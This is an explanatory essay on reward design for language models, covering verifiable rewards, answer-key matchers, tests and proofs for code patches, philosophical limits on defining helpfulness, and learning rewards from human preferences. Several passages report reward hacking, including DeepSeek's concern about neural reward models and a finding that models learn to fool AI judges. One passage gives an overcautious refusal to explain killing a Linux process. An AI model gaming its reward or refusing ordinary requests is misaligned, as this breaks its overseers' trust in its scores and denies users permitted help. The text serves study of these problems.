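A right answer earns the same reward in every row, but it has the most influence when it is rare. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages, because if a right answer earned 10 instead of 1, the average and the standard deviation would both be ten times as large.

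### From Tulu 3 to general use

Researchers had already trained models on whether their code ran correctly or they solved mathematics problems correctly. In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert and his co-workers named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and made it one stage in training a general-purpose chatbot. Roughly half of their 30,000 or so prompts were mathematics problems with a stored answer, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program could check, such as a limit on length.

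The smaller model's score rose modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. The larger model did not improve on the word problems, where it already scored 93.5%. Adding a preference model's score to the verifier's gave noisier results than using the verifier alone.

Two months later, DeepSeek took the method further with R1-Zero. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human-written examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.

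DeepSeek said it didn't use neural reward models (networks that score answers, such as preference models) on reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. Neither reason implies that a network can't recognise good mathematics. DeepSeek had no verifier for helpfulness, so it used a preference model for that in training the finished R1. It did so only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more steps might have led to reward hacking.

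R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and nothing in its reward discouraged this. DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning as well as right answers, so for R1 it added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

In a review that Willison quotes, Andrej Karpathy called training with verifiable rewards the major new stage developers added in 2025. The basic calculation was still in use in 2026, when *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards.

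### Answer keys

Checking a model's final answer against an answer key is useful only if the stored answer is right and the matching program can recognise it in other forms. A model that writes "3 hours" where the key has "180 minutes" may receive a reward of 0.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs that match mathematical answers by fixed rules. When the programs accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a hard set of problems. In general science, one of the programs rejected 53% of right answers. These wrong rejections tend to become more common as models improve, because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers can take more complicated forms.

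When the program rejects a correct answer because of how it was written, training steers the model away from that answer. If the program misses one of the two right answers in the group of eight, the missed one gets an advantage of −0.38 and the other gets +2.65. Huang and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with a rule-based program alone and once with a small language model rechecking the answers the program rejected. The average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0% with the program alone and 57.3% with the recheck.

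Many questions don't suit rule-based matching. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems from real exams had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

How reliably a program can check an answer depends heavily on the answer's form. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *VerifyBench* that a widely used matching program gave the correct verdict on 83.6% of numerical answers, 72.0% of algebraic expressions and only 8.6% of answers in words. Half of the answers in the test were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 50%. The 8.6% probably means that the program often failed to give a usable verdict. One open language model scored above 92% on every type of answer, which makes AI judges attractive for checking answers, but Huang and colleagues found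 that a model could learn to fool some of them.

### Tests and proofs

When a program passes its tests, we know that it gave the expected results on the inputs somebody chose to try. We have to assume it would do as well on other inputs.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined that assumption using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a patch (a change to the code) to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the patch. Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 85.0% of the problems. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which its patches behaved differently from the human fix. When patches with such differences were counted as failures, the pass rate fell to 58.2%, which means that nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test failed this check. That may overstate the number of real errors, since a patch can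 differ from the human fix on an input where the original request allowed either behaviour.

A proof checker can verify a program for every input at once. It needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and it checks each step of a proof that the program meets that specification. In one problem, a chart-drawing library cut off part of a plot. The specification for the fix requires a frame that contains every point and touches the outermost point on each side.

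The guarantee still depends on things outside the proof. Proving facts about every function the new code uses would take too long, so Ma and colleagues made assumptions about those functions and checked the assumptions by running the functions on many inputs. They also had to translate between Python and a language the proof checker can read. Nobody can prove that the specification matches what the person who reported the problem wanted, because that person wrote in ordinary English.

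In practice, writing the specification was the hardest part. The model's success rate rose from 85.0% to about 95% when Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, but didn't improve when the model had to write its own. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour. Keles, who writes about software verification, notes that even a perfect prover doesn't supply the right theorem to prove. In pure mathematics somebody has often stated the theorem already, which helps to explain why proof checking works so well there, although mathematicians disagree about whether proofs are all they want.

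A specification can't describe a code change that doesn't affect what the program computes. Ma and colleagues' method failed completely on 22 of 266 larger tasks, and most of those 22 involved only renaming or moving code. A clearer name can still matter a lot to the next person who reads the program.

### Simulators and laboratory measurements

A simulator shows that a policy works in a model of the world. For chess, the model is complete, because a program that applies the rules includes everything that decides who wins. But a simulated robot may learn to walk on a floor with slightly more grip than any real floor, and then fall over on a real one. The designer has to assume that the simulation is accurate wherever the policy relies on it, including in situations the designer never thought to examine.

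A laboratory measurement avoids that problem by testing results in the real world. The DeepSeek-R1 paper suggests that models could one day check their results with chemical or biological reagents. An experiment might establish that a new compound binds to a certain protein, assuming the instrument works and the sample is clean, but the goal is usually to make patients better. Measuring that takes a clinical trial, which is far too slow to score millions of attempts.

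### What makes a goal easy to check

The sorting program meets nearly all of Wei's five conditions for easy verification and Karpathy's three, while the reply to the frightened parent fully meets few of them. Karpathy's conditions, in the post that Willison quotes, are that attempts use few resources, that scoring is automatic, and that a system can start each attempt afresh.

| Condition | Sorting program | Fever reply |
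|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good (Wei) | Yes | Mostly on the warning signs, less on the tone |
| A check takes seconds (Wei) | Yes | A careful reading takes minutes |
| Many checks can run at once (Wei) | Yes | Only as many as there are raters |
| The check tracks quality closely (Wei) | Yes, for correctness | Parents may not notice what is missing |
| Answers can be ranked by degree (Wei) | Not by a right-or-wrong check | Often, since a rater can compare two replies |
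| A new attempt can start afresh (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes for the text, no for the parent's night |
| Many attempts are affordable (Karpathy) | Yes | Yes to write, no to try on real parents |
| Each attempt gets an automatic reward (Karpathy) | Yes | Only for the parts a program can check |

The fever reply does better on ranking by degree. A right-or-wrong check gives every wrong answer the same score. *RLPR* (2025) gives the example of a question whose answer is 200, where 199 is generally a better attempt than 1 but both receive no reward. Wei accepts that most benchmarks lack graded scores and suggests averaging right-or-wrong results over many questions.

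Keles thinks learning needs signs of progress as well as good checking. We can check a large number's proposed prime factors by multiplying them, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how to improve. Averaging over many questions would help if some of the numbers were small enough to factor. If every attempt fails, the average reward and every advantage are zero, so this kind of training needs at least an occasional success. Wei's claim that AI will solve all tasks that are solvable and easy to verify may still be true.

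### Making a goal checkable

Wei points out that a task can become easier to verify without changing. An expert needs some time to mark an attempt at a hard competition problem, but once somebody has written down the correct answer, a program can mark attempts instantly.

Su and colleagues took 638,000 multiple-choice questions from university-level exams in at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and psychology. They deleted the wrong options, had the model write its own answer, and used the correct option, written by an expert, as the key. Two different language models largely agreed on which answers matched the key, which shows that the matching was consistent, though two models can make the same mistake.

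*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training an image-reading model on visual tasks that rules or an outside program could check, along with more than a million science and mathematics problems that include images. The team ran the model on each problem 16 times and discarded those it never solved or solved more than 75% of the time. This removed questions the model would have learned little from, and probably some with faulty answers.

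Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the matching program in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. After the model reasons, their method inserts the stored answer and uses the probability the model gives it as the reward. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained this way scored 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for one trained with a verifier. The method still needs an answer key, and the team kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens.

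A paediatrician could prepare for the fever reply in the same way, by listing in advance the warning signs that any good reply must contain. A program or an AI judge could then check for them. This makes part of the reply verifiable, though the paediatrician still has to judge, once, before training starts, which signs belong on the list. Test suites also depend on judgement. Keles doubts that any two people would write the same tests for the same system, so a passing score partly reflects what one programmer thought worth testing.

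### Whether checking is easier than producing

The approach relies on answers being easier to check than to produce. They often are. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But Wei gives examples where checking takes as long as doing the work, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

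Even in mathematics, an answer can be far harder to check than to produce. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Whoever sets the task can avoid this problem by asking for the primes as well. More generally, they can reject any answer that comes without evidence that is easy to check.

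That works best for claims that something exists. If someone says a program has a security flaw, they can supply an input that triggers it, and anyone can run the program on that input. The claim that a program has no flaws is much harder to support, because no single example establishes it. A proof sometimes can, with the limits described above. "This reply leaves out nothing important" is a claim of the same type, and checking it requires much of the medical knowledge needed to write the reply. The parent asked because they lack that knowledge.

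### When the tests pass and people still say no

Software is a good place to compare automatic checks with human judgement because people normally review the same code that the tests check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. About 38% of the model's attempts passed the developers' tests. METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

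Four of the 15 attempts passed all the tests. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that the passing attempts would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the time a developer had needed to do the work from scratch. It warned against taking the exact numbers too seriously because the sample was small, the projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

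In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers were not told which patches were human, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a full score, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automatic tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human developer would. The newest model dates from 2025. METR suspects that better instructions would remove many of the faults.

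Maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so one maintainer's verdict is a noisy measure of whether code is good.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting AI patches point to two weaknesses in the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem, or broke something else. More thorough tests or a proof based on a good specification would catch many of these. Other patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and no test of the program's behaviour would reveal that, however many inputs it covered.

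Reviewers may also hold AI-written code to a different standard. The survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For every type of change, more reviewers rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. For reorganisations of existing code, 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. This could be prejudice, or a reasonable response to experience with AI code.

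*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) provides some evidence of prejudice against AI-written code. Participants chose between two patches for a security flaw, both written by AI. Most ignored the labels, but participants tended to switch to the other patch when it was labelled as human-written. Such prejudice can't explain METR's result, because the maintainers in that study didn't know who had written what.

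The participants in the security experiment also preferred patches that came with a clear explanation, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), engineers responsible for the code strongly preferred AI fixes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

A developer could build some of these preferences into the verifier. Programs already check formatting, and a new test is simple to run on both versions of the code. A rule for identifying clear explanations is much less obvious.

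## Why helpfulness and similar values resist definition

The maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR used their judgement in two ways. When they noticed that a patch broke another feature, their judgement was evidence of something that was true before anyone looked. They also rejected patches for ignoring the project's conventions, which are whatever its maintainers accept, so in those cases their judgement was part of what made the style wrong.

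### Judgement as evidence and judgement as part of the goal

Helpfulness combines these two roles, as the fever reply shows. Whether a rash that doesn't fade under pressure calls for urgent care doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so judgement has an evidential role here. A doctor's opinion is evidence, but a large clinical study is better evidence, and if the two conflict, the doctor is probably wrong.

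Tact, by contrast, is partly constituted by judgement, because people's reaction to a reply is part of what makes it tactful or tactless. If thoughtful people who understood the parent's situation all found a reply tactless, no instrument could show that it had been tactful. A single rater can still be wrong. A tired rater may misread a sentence, or not know that the parent has already lost a child, and would withdraw the verdict on learning more.

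The distinction affects how a designer should handle disagreement. If two doctors disagree about the rash, at least one is wrong, and averaging many opinions should get closer to the truth unless the errors are biased in the same direction. Two parents who disagree about whether a joke would have helped may each be right about themselves, and the average of their ratings may describe a reply that suits neither.

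A single rating usually mixes the two roles. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Those raters judged accuracy poorly, but their dislike of the short answers is harder to call a mistake, because how an answer reads to people is part of how good it is.

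### What helping someone involves

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) analyse helpfulness as a two-step calculation in which we estimate the recipient's goals, then judge whether an act helped to achieve them. They compare this with calling a research paper novel, which requires knowing what the field had already established. Likewise, a list of warning signs might be what a new parent needs but useless to a paediatric nurse who already knows them and wants to know which hospital is open.

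Estimating a user's goals depends mostly on evidence, which is often thin. A frightened parent might ask only what to do, but she probably also wants to know whether to leave the house now and whether she can safely sleep, and perhaps wants reassurance that she isn't being foolish.

Goals can also rest on mistakes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a person who wants to smoke only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health. An assistant could serve the wish the person has or the wish they would have if they knew the facts. Better estimates of the person's goals won't settle which of these counts as helping.

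Judging whether the act served the goals again involves both roles. Whether the advice made the child safer is a question of cause and effect, but whether the reply treated the parent with respect depends partly on how people would take it.

A simpler definition is easier to train on. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that a helpful AI clearly attempts to perform the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless this is harmful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that developers often equate being helpful with not being evasive. This reduces help to following requests as stated and leaves out help that goes beyond a request or questions it. For example, cutting instructions would probably not help a parent who asks how to cut up an adult painkiller for a toddler.

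### Three replies and four rules

Suppose a designer tries to write down what makes a reply to the parent helpful, starting from three candidates.

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Calm | It's natural to be scared, and most fevers pass. Go to hospital now if she is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe or has a rash that doesn't fade when pressed. If not, offer small drinks and check on her during the night. |
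| Dismissive | It's natural to be scared, and most fevers pass. Parents read about children who are hard to wake, struggle to breathe or have a rash that doesn't fade when pressed, but that's rare. Offer small drinks and get some sleep. |
| Frightening | It's natural to be scared, because fevers can kill. Go to hospital now if she is hard to wake, is struggling to breathe or has a rash that doesn't fade when pressed. By then it may be too late, so don't take your eyes off her. |

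The replies are about the same length, begin with the same words and name the same three signs. They therefore all satisfy a rule that requires a reply to acknowledge the fear and name the signs, although the dismissive reply might lead to the child's death.

The designer adds a rule that the reply must tell the parent to go to hospital if any sign is present. This excludes the dismissive reply but not the frightening one. A further rule against mentioning death or being too late excludes the frightening reply, leaving only the calm one. The rules now give the right result on all three examples.

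Then another parent writes that his daughter has a rash that doesn't fade, but he doesn't want to bother the hospital at night. A good reply might tell him bluntly that she could die without treatment, but the rules forbid saying so. The designer makes an exception for parents who report a warning sign. The next parent reports no such sign, but her first child died of meningitis, and she asks directly whether this child could have it too. A reply that avoids mentioning death would be evasive and possibly cruel.

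The rule "mention death only when it is appropriate" covers all these cases, but only someone who already understands what a frightened parent needs can apply it. A concept is codifiable if someone who lacks it could apply it correctly by following a finite rule, so "appropriate" is not codifiable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain success from principles that guide action. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but a trader can't act on it directly. "Serve the person's goals" likewise correctly describes what makes a reply helpful, but a programmer couldn't turn it into a check without a way to identify those goals and tell whether a reply served them.

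A longer list of rules might still work, because these failures may only mean that the designer stopped too early. Anyone who thinks every such list must fail needs a separate argument.

### Thick concepts

Bernard Williams made the idea of a thick concept, one that evaluates and describes at once, well known in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) illustrates it with film reviews. Calling a film "dull" or "perfunctory" both condemns and describes it, whereas calling it "bad" is a thin evaluation, because it condemns the film without saying what is wrong with it. "Tactful", "cruel" and "helpful" seem to be thick in the same way as "dull".

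Some philosophers think analysis can separate the two parts. Roberts gives the simplest version of their view:

x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good in virtue of being T.

Here T stands for a description that makes no value judgement. If we could find T, reward design would be much easier, because a programmer could write a check for T without using the word "good".

The philosopher John McDowell doubted that thick concepts, such as tactfulness, always have a description that people could master without making any evaluation. He attacks the view that they do in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If tactfulness had such a description, an outsider who had no idea why anyone cares about other people's feelings could learn it and pick out tactful remarks as reliably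 as anyone else.

Suppose an outsider defines tact as avoiding subjects that the listener finds painful. This definition fails when a friend rightly raises a painful subject because silence would hurt more. To recognise such cases, the outsider has to understand what tact is for. Williams made a similar point, but he thought an observer who grasped the point of a thick concept could learn to predict how people use it without sharing their values. If he was right, a language model wouldn't have to care about tact to recognise it.

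Roberts argues that this argument fails as a general case against splitting thick concepts into parts. We could, for instance, say that "tactful" means "good in how it handles someone's feelings". That separates a description from an evaluation, but it gives a programmer nothing to check, because recognising good handling takes the same judgement as recognising tact. Reward design depends on whether anyone can state T in neutral terms, and splitting a concept into parts doesn't settle that.

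The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen doubts that thick words are evaluative in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the example of "lewd", which might simply mean "sexually explicit". Listeners would then infer disapproval because most people who use the word disapprove. Väyrynen may be right about "lewd", which has an obvious neutral synonym, but nobody has offered one for "tactful".

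### How people go on to new cases

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives the fullest version of the case against rules. Its main example is kindness, which McDowell describes as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person pays proper attention to other people's feelings, but also has to recognise when sparing someone's feelings would be wrong because somebody else has a right that matters more. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others.

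If that is correct, a designer can't write a complete rule for kindness and then a separate one for honesty. The dismissive reply, for example, is gentle, but few people would call it kind once they noticed the risk it left the parent to take.

McDowell then claims that however subtle a code of conduct is, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. He offers little direct support for this beyond Aristotle's remark that generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He spends more effort on an assumption that makes people resist the claim, that anyone who behaves consistently must be following a rule that could be written down.

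The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and sees nothing odd about it. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both the usual rule and this strange one. Any finite sample of the usual sequence would also fit some strange rule. The pupil might even have said "I'm adding 2 each time", meaning something unusual by it.

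McDowell doesn't think we should worry that people will actually do this. He argues that our confidence rests on shared human reactions, which the philosopher Stanley Cavell called "routes of interest and feeling". We learn a word in some situations and extend it to others in much the same way as other people do. If even arithmetic relies on such agreement, relying on it doesn't make judgements of kindness arbitrary.

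This answers an objection, but it doesn't show that kindness has no rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, arguments like this seem to apply wherever people use concepts, so they don't identify anything special about morality. McDowell accepts that "add 2" has a rule that can be stated, and that each next number follows from it as in a proof. "Sorted" has such a rule too. The evidence that kindness is different still has to come from the fact that written rules for it keep failing.

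McDowell also objects to picturing good judgement as adding up the weights of different considerations. Suppose someone skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. In his view, a person with good judgement is struck by the friend's trouble rather than the party, and no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could settle which fact should stand out on every occasion. Sometimes a consideration that would normally matter stops counting altogether, rather than being outweighed, as danger does for a brave person who sees what must be done.

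Holists about reasons believe that the same fact can count differently in different situations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A joke might relieve one frightened parent and insult another, so a fixed number of points for humour would be wrong for at least one of them. Defenders of moral principles reply that there may be only finitely many conditions that change how a joke counts, and that we could list them. A rule that included these conditions would be longer, but it could still be written.

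### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, make the strongest case that there is a pattern to find in moral judgements. They begin with someone who judges an action wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result.

People learn words such as "right" and "kind" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that others mostly accept. This would be inexplicable if kind acts had nothing in common that a learner could detect, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern at the level of ordinary description. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) sets out their second argument, which is that a word applies to a thing because of how that thing is, so the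 things it correctly applies to must have something in common.

McDowell describes a pupil who sees a few instances, hears some talk about why each was the thing to do, and can then handle new ones. He finds this remarkable, but thinks it would be even harder to explain how the pupil guessed a universal formula from so little. He suggests instead that, given a common human nature and a shared way of life, this teaching changes which similarities a person notices.

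Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument requires a pattern that people can detect, while McDowell denies that there is a formula people could state, and both could be right. For example, most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the claim that evaluative concepts are "shapeless". In the weak version, the meaning of "kind" includes no neutral description, but someone who collected all the kind acts might still discover a neutral pattern they share. The strong version is that no such pattern exists. Only the strong version would stop a machine from learning the concept, and according to the encyclopedia, studying the meanings of words isn't enough to establish it.

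A pattern may also depend on people. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that there is no reason in physics to group tin openers together, since they come in many forms and share only a purpose. Children learn to recognise them anyway. *Patterns, Particularism and Seeing the Similarity* (2002) argues that patterns in the use of words come from people's practice of seeing things as similar, so speakers help to create the pattern when they judge what is similar. If so, the pattern is real, but a learner with a different sense of similarity might find another one in the same examples.

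Nearly all philosophers agree that two situations can't differ in kindness without differing in some other way. In principle, then, a list could pair every fully described situation with the right verdict. Neither side counts such a list as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. But a reward function only has to return the right number, not explain it, so a pattern too complicated to be a moral principle could still be a reward function.

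### A claimed proof about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims something much stronger, that no formal specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the uncertainty, measured in bits, about whether a situation is really harmful. I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know what the specification contains. Young's theorem is that

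I(O;I) < H(O)

for any specification of something external to it, which means that some uncertainty always remains.

The proof assumes what it needs to show. Young reasons that because real harm lies outside the specification, the harm must contain information that the specification lacks. But whether a list is sorted is also a fact outside the program that checks the list. If half the lists in a test are sorted, there is one bit of uncertainty about each list. A correct checker removes that whole bit, so its output contains all the information about whether the list is sorted, which Young's reasoning implies is impossible.

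A more serious difficulty is that people mean different things by the same word, which Young measures as "semantic entropy". If half of people count emotional distress as harm and half count only physical injury, the semantic entropy is one bit, and no single specification will match everybody's usage. But a designer can choose one meaning, or use a different specification for each group. That choice may be contentious, but information theory doesn't rule it out.

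In Young's medical example, a system must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. "Minimise harm" doesn't specify whether to reduce total harm or protect the worst-off person. If neither choice is really less harmful, as can happen when values are incommensurable, there is no correct ranking for the specification to capture.

Young also conjectures that no finite amount of learning can fully capture an ambiguous concept, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible pattern. But human concepts aren't a random sample of every possible pattern, and people learn them from finite experience. If the argument were sound, people couldn't fully learn what harm is either. Young's practical advice, that AI systems should be cautious where they are uncertain, is sensible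 and doesn't depend on the theorem.

### What a neural network could learn

A concept can be computable even if no short rule defines it. People can often see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and language models write grammatical English although linguists have never finished writing down its rules. The models do this with a huge set of numbers adjusted using examples.

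In a strict sense, those numbers are a rule. Someone with no idea of kindness could in principle do a network's multiplications by hand and reach the same verdict. If the verdict were always right, kindness would be codifiable, even though nobody could understand the rule by reading it. McDowell's claim about mechanical rules implies that any such network would eventually give a verdict that strikes people as wrong, but he doesn't show why it must. He also allows that a physical mechanism may underlie human judgement, and if brains can apply the concept, it is unclear why no other physical system could.

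Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn much of the role that evaluative words play by imitating human writing, which may be why the models often use such words appropriately. They propose putting this knowledge inside a more structured model of human decisions. That model would apply each evaluative concept separately, combine the results where people are willing to trade one value for another, leave the remaining options unranked, and then choose.

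A network could go wrong in the way Wittgenstein's pupil does. It might agree with people about every one of 100,000 rated replies and still judge the next one differently. We expect a child who learns the word "tactful" to go on using it as we do, because the child shares our nature and much of our way of life. A network has had neither a body nor a childhood, though it has read an enormous amount by people who had both. That reading makes some agreement likely, but a designer has to test how far the agreement extends, and the tests, like the rated replies, can cover only a finite number of cases.

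De Font-Reaulx calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than they reveal through their behaviour. A music service can predict whether someone will like a new band because it has data on millions of similar choices, but no such data exists for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe.

His solution is that most values depend on other values. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because he knows that people want to stay healthy. In his model, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. For an outcome o with one relevant consequence x, this comes to

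V(o) = r(o) + [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

where r(o) is the value of o in itself and P means probability. Suppose a vaccine raises someone's chance of avoiding flu from 90% to 96%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 units more than catching it. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, it is worth 0.06 × 100, or 6 units. A system that knew how much the person disliked flu could work this out without ever seeing them choose a vaccine.

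This method could cover much of helpfulness. A system that knows medicine, and knows that the parent wants her child to be safe, can infer that she would want to be told about a danger sign she has never heard of. The method helps less with tact. If people value considerate treatment for its own sake, the system can't derive it from a deeper value, and still has to recognise what counts as considerate in new situations.

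### Helpful, honest and harmless

Developers have often aimed for qualities such as helpfulness without defining them. Askell and colleagues proposed that AI systems should be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because these criteria are "simple and memorable". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise an influential 2022 paper in which Anthropic researchers mostly let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They also criticise later papers for reporting progress on all three criteria without explaining what the criteria meant.

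The criteria also conflict. A system that avoids all possible harm may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen process on a Linux computer, while one that is never evasive may assist with dangerous requests. Raters see isolated texts, but many harms appear only when people use a system in a particular setting. Agreeing with a user can be supportive in one conversation and dangerous in another. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that any amount of feedback would let a general-purpose system reliably tell such cases apart. They point to the variety of situations, which shows that the task is hard but not that it is impossible.

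The demand for clearer definitions is in tension with the complaint that developers reduce helpfulness to obedience, because obedience has a fairly clear definition and leaves so much out as a result. If McDowell is even roughly right, a precise definition of "helpful" would make raters more consistent but wrong in more of the unusual cases. Guidelines with worked examples would probably do better, since people learn the concept from examples.

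Their question about whose judgement counts is harder to answer. They point out that raters have an incentive to give the scores they think their employers want, and that even honest raters may not represent the people who will use the system. For medical accuracy, a developer can correct for this by comparing the raters' scores with specialists' judgement or clinical evidence. Tact has no independent standard, only other people's judgement, so a developer who chooses the raters also partly chooses what the model will learn to treat as tactful.

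## Learning a reward from human preferences

People can usually say which of two replies is more tactful, even if they couldn't write down a rule for tact. RLHF relies on that ability, so nobody has to define the goal before training starts.

### A backflip nobody had to define

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They were unsure how to write a suitable reward by hand. Instead, a person watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

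The robot trained on the current estimate of the reward while the person compared clips of its latest attempts and a network used those comparisons to revise the estimate. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the results were sometimes bizarre. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

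The person could also say that two clips were equally good or couldn't be compared. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data, although the finished reward function still ranks those pairs.

A backflip reward can be written by hand, and *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used one as a baseline. So the 2017 result concerns a goal that people could recognise before anyone had written a reward function for it, but it doesn't show that nobody could write one. It may be impossible to write a reward function for tact.

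### From percentages to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If 73% of people prefer A, the gap in reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 2 means that 88% prefer A, and a gap of 5 means that more than 99% do.

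Most pairs get only one verdict, so developers can't calculate the percentages directly. Instead, they train a network to score answers, with a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. Over many similar pairs, the total penalty is smallest when the score gaps correspond to the percentages. Because the network takes the text of an answer as input, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

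The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. A high score shows that people would probably choose an answer over the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the answer is good. The model also assumes that these differences add up. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C, regardless of what people would actually choose.

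In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert doubts that real preferences are so orderly. They change while people are labelling and depend on how the interface presents the choice. Even so, nearly all developers train on pairs of answers, partly because people find it easier to be consistent when comparing two answers than when scoring each one.

Training on these scores works much as it does with a verifier, and developers often use the same kind of penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version.

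### What Anthropic's raters were choosing

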